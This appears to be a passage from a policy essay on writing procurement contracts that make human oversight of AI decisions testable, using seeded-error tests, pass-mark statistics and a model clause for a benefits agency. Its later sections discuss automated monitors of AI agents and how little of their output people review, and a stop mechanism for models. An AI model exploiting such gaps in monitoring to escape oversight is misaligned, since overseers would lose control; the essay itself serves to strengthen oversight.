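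**Competence and authority.** Initial training may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI gradually lose the skills they need to oversee it, and recommend that these people regularly do the task unaided. They also recommend against assigning oversight to anyone who gains when the output is approved. In a benefits office, that includes a supervisor with a target for cases closed per day. A product's design can also discourage disagreement, for instance by accepting an approval with one click but requiring a written reason for a change.

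OpenAI has published a stop condition with a time limit. In November 2026, it released *Managing frontier AI risk*, which set out its safeguards from training to release, and *Control Room*, which described the system that tracks and stops models in its research infrastructure. OpenAI says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the control system itself goes down. Anyone with access could test both claims. But the 35 seconds don't include the time OpenAI takes to notice a problem, so a buyer that copies this limit needs a separate one for detection.

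A log of what the reviewer looked at can help explain a missed error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on business briefs, some with a wrong figure. All 20 reviews that looked up a source line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, and none of the 16 that missed it had looked up such a line. Human reviewers will be less consistent, but if the log shows that they missed an error without opening the relevant document, the buyer knows to check their workload or the screen before blaming their judgment.

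**Detection rate.** In a seeded-error test, the buyer mixes known wrong outputs into the reviewers' normal work and counts how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries" and suggest giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose effectiveness needs to be evaluated directly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes the share of seeded flaws that reviewers miss as one measure of oversight inside AI companies.

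### Two thousand cases a day

Suppose an agency decides 2,000 short applications a day for a $300 winter heating grant. Its software gets 5% of them wrong, or 100 a day. Reviewers work seven hours a day, and reading an application carefully takes four minutes.

With four reviewers, the agency has 28 hours of review time, or about 50 seconds per case. Four minutes per case would take just over 133 hours. Nineteen reviewers would fall just short, so the agency needs 20. The detection rates below are assumptions, because no experiment has measured them for 50-second or four-minute reviews of these applications.

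| | Four reviewers | Twenty reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 50 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Assumed detection rate | 30% | 80% |
| Wrong decisions caught each day | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong decisions missed each day | 70 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions missed in a 250-day year | 17,500 | 5,000 |

Either column would satisfy a contract that requires only "a human in the loop". The 16 extra reviewers add 112 hours of work a day and catch 50 more errors, so each extra error caught takes a little over two hours. If an hour costs $40, that is about $90 per error. Spending $90 to correct a $300 grant seems reasonable. For a $50 grant, the agency might do better to improve the software or simply pay borderline applicants.

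Reviewers can also change correct decisions to wrong ones. If they do this to 2% of the 1,900 correct cases, they create 38 new errors a day. With 20 reviewers, the agency still ends up with 58 wrong decisions instead of 100, but with four it ends up with 108, slightly more than with no review. A test therefore has to include correct cases as well as wrong ones, or a team could pass by rejecting everything.

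The reviewers' success rate would matter in real benefit programmes too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of AI-flagged errors in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. Seventeen jurisdictions met the study's error target when reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors the AI had flagged, and 21 met it when reviewers corrected all of them, although the AI was equally good at finding errors in both simulations.

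### Setting the pass mark

The agency wants reviewers to catch at least 80% of errors and plans to test them with 100 planted errors. A pass mark of 80 would be unfair, because a team whose true rate is exactly 80% meets the requirement but would sometimes catch fewer than 80 by chance.

If the team has the same independent chance of catching each error, the standard deviation of its score is

√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4.

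A pass mark of 80 would fail this team in 44% of tests. To fail it in no more than 5%, the agency has to set the mark about 1.65 standard deviations lower, at 80 − 1.65 × 4 = 73.4. An exact binomial calculation gives a mark of 73, which the team would miss in 3.4% of tests. It would miss a mark of 74 in 5.6%.

| Team's true detection rate | Chance of passing at 73 | At 80 | At 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
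| 30% | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| 70% | 30% | 2% | Almost none |
| 80% | 97% | 56% | 5% |
| 90% | Almost certain | Almost certain | 88% |

With a pass mark of 73, a supplier that has kept its promise is unlikely to lose payment through bad luck, but a team with a true rate of 70% will still pass three times in ten. A pass mark of 87 gives the agency strong evidence that a passing team's true rate is above 80%, but it fails many teams that meet that rate. The parties have to decide in the contract who bears this risk. For a first acceptance test, 73 seems fairer, because payment depends on the result and the agency can test again later.

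A larger test makes the choice easier. With 400 planted errors and a pass mark of 307, a team that catches 80% of errors on average still fails about 5% of the time, but a team that catches 70% passes only about once in 500 tests. All of these figures are somewhat optimistic because reviewers differ in ability, so a team's scores vary more than the formula assumes.

### The clause before and after

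The agency's first draft reads:

> The supplier shall ensure appropriate human oversight of the system's decisions.

A supplier could meet that with four reviewers, one reviewer or the "confirm all" button. A version that a test can fail might read:

> 1. The system shall not issue a decision until a reviewer has confirmed, changed or referred that individual case.
> 2. The system shall show the reviewer the applicant's original documents. It shall hide its proposed decision until the reviewer has recorded a provisional one.
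> 3. The system shall give no reviewer more than 105 cases in a seven-hour shift. The agency shall provide at least 20 reviewers each working day who have each passed the agency's test for deciding applications unaided.
> 4. A reviewer may change any decision without another person's approval. Changing a decision shall take no more steps than confirming it.
> 5. The system shall stop issuing decisions within 35 seconds of an order from the duty manager, and whenever its review log fails.
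> 6. For each case, the system shall log which documents the reviewer opened and when, the provisional and final decisions, and the version of the model.
> 7. Over 20 working days, the agency shall mix 100 wrong outputs and 200 correct ones into the reviewers' normal work. The reviewers shall change or refer at least 73 of the wrong outputs and no more than 8 of the correct ones.
> 8. If the reviewers miss either target, the agency may withhold acceptance, and the payment due on acceptance, until they pass another test with new cases.
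> 9. The agency shall repeat the test every six months and before it accepts a new version of the model. If the reviewers fail a repeat test, the agency may reduce the monthly fee by 20% until they pass.

The limit of 105 cases comes from dividing a seven-hour shift by four minutes per case. It also gives the supplier some protection. If the agency sends only four reviewers, the system releases 420 decisions a day and the other 1,580 wait, so it is clear that the agency's staffing caused the delay.

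Paragraph 8 needs one more rule, because a failed test does not show whether the product or the staff caused the failure. The agency can find out which by giving a second group of its reviewers the same cases without the software's output. If that group catches 85% and the group using the product catches 60%, the product probably caused the failure, and the supplier should repair it and pay for the new test. If both groups catch 60%, the agency needs better reviewers or more time per case, and the supplier should not lose its payment.

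### Cost, gaming and small suppliers

The main cost of this clause is staff. Preparing the test costs much less. If two experts each spend ten minutes on every one of 300 test cases, they need 100 hours in total, less than the 16 extra reviewers work in a day. An agency that cannot afford 20 reviewers can limit the clause's first paragraph to refusals, as the benefits office did. Four reviewers can then spend four minutes on each refusal, provided the software refuses no more than 420 applications a day.

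Suppliers can also game a detection rate (Goodhart's law). The agency should choose the test cases itself, keep them secret and use new ones each time, so that a supplier cannot prepare for them as eClinicalWorks allegedly did with its 16 drug codes. The cases should include omissions, and the agency should test ordinary staff, like the nuclear plants.

Even in a well-run test, seeded errors measure only how well people catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out. *Counting the Bandages* adds that planted defects can make detection look better than it is, perhaps because invented mistakes are often cruder than real ones. The best source of test cases is probably the agency's record of errors found on appeal, with personal details changed.

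The agency can also check real decisions after review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether a person reviewed each output and whether any defect was found during the review, afterwards or once the output was in use. If experts re-read 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, the agency can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its decisions are wrong. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of clean checks. *Counting the Bandages* uses the same rule to decide when a buyer may safely skip review.

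A harder problem is that reviewers may recognise test cases, concentrate on those and relax on the rest, so that the test measures how well they spot tests. In the clause above, the 300 test cases make up less than 1% of the cases over the 20 days, and the planted errors raise the share of wrong outputs only from 5% to about 5.2%. Planting many more errors would also make reviewers look better than they are, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. In a 2005 experiment on visual search, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

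Airports have used this method for years. X-ray machines insert fake weapons into images of passengers' bags, then show the screener a notice that the weapon was a test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a manager could reuse the data to judge individuals. The agency's test would be poorly suited to judging individuals, because with 100 planted errors split among 20 reviewers, each person sees only about five.

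Small suppliers may find the clause harder to meet than large ones, because a lock, a log and a way to insert test cases cost about the same to build whether a product has one customer or a hundred. A buyer can reduce the burden by preparing the test cases itself, running the first trial before the product is finished, and paying part of the price once the lock and log work. It can also fit the test to its caseload. An office that handles 20 applications a day could have an expert re-read all of them for a month instead of planting errors. The pass mark should not be lower for small suppliers, because a wrong refusal does the same harm whoever wrote the software.

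A clear test might even help some small suppliers. A large company can rely on its reputation and lawyers when the clause is vague, but a clear test lets a smaller company show that reviewers catch more errors with its screen.

### Tasks that nobody can check

A caseload limit of 105 a day would halt work that is too fast or too plentiful for any realistic number of reviewers to check. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at leading AI companies review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside those companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

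A buyer in this position can instead plant bad actions and measure how many the automated monitors flag, then separately measure how many of the flagged ones people judge correctly. If the monitors flag 90%, and people review every flagged action and judge 80% of them correctly, the two together catch 72%. If people see only one flagged action in 2,000, as at Anthropic, human review adds almost nothing to the detection rate, however good the reviewers are. The buyer then depends on the monitors and on limits to what an agent can do, such as letting it draft payments but not send them.

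Other tasks leave enough time for review but have no agreed answer, such as assessing whether a family needs a social worker's visit. The agency can find this out with little effort while preparing its test. If two experts often disagree about which outputs are wrong, it cannot calculate a detection rate. It may be able to test parts of the task, such as whether the assessment quotes the records correctly and mentions every previous report of harm. For the overall judgment, it would have to let a social worker form her own view from the file, with the software's assessment as a second opinion, or keep the software out of that decision. If nobody knows how often a reviewer is right, the agency should not count her as a safeguard the way a chemical plant counts an operator.
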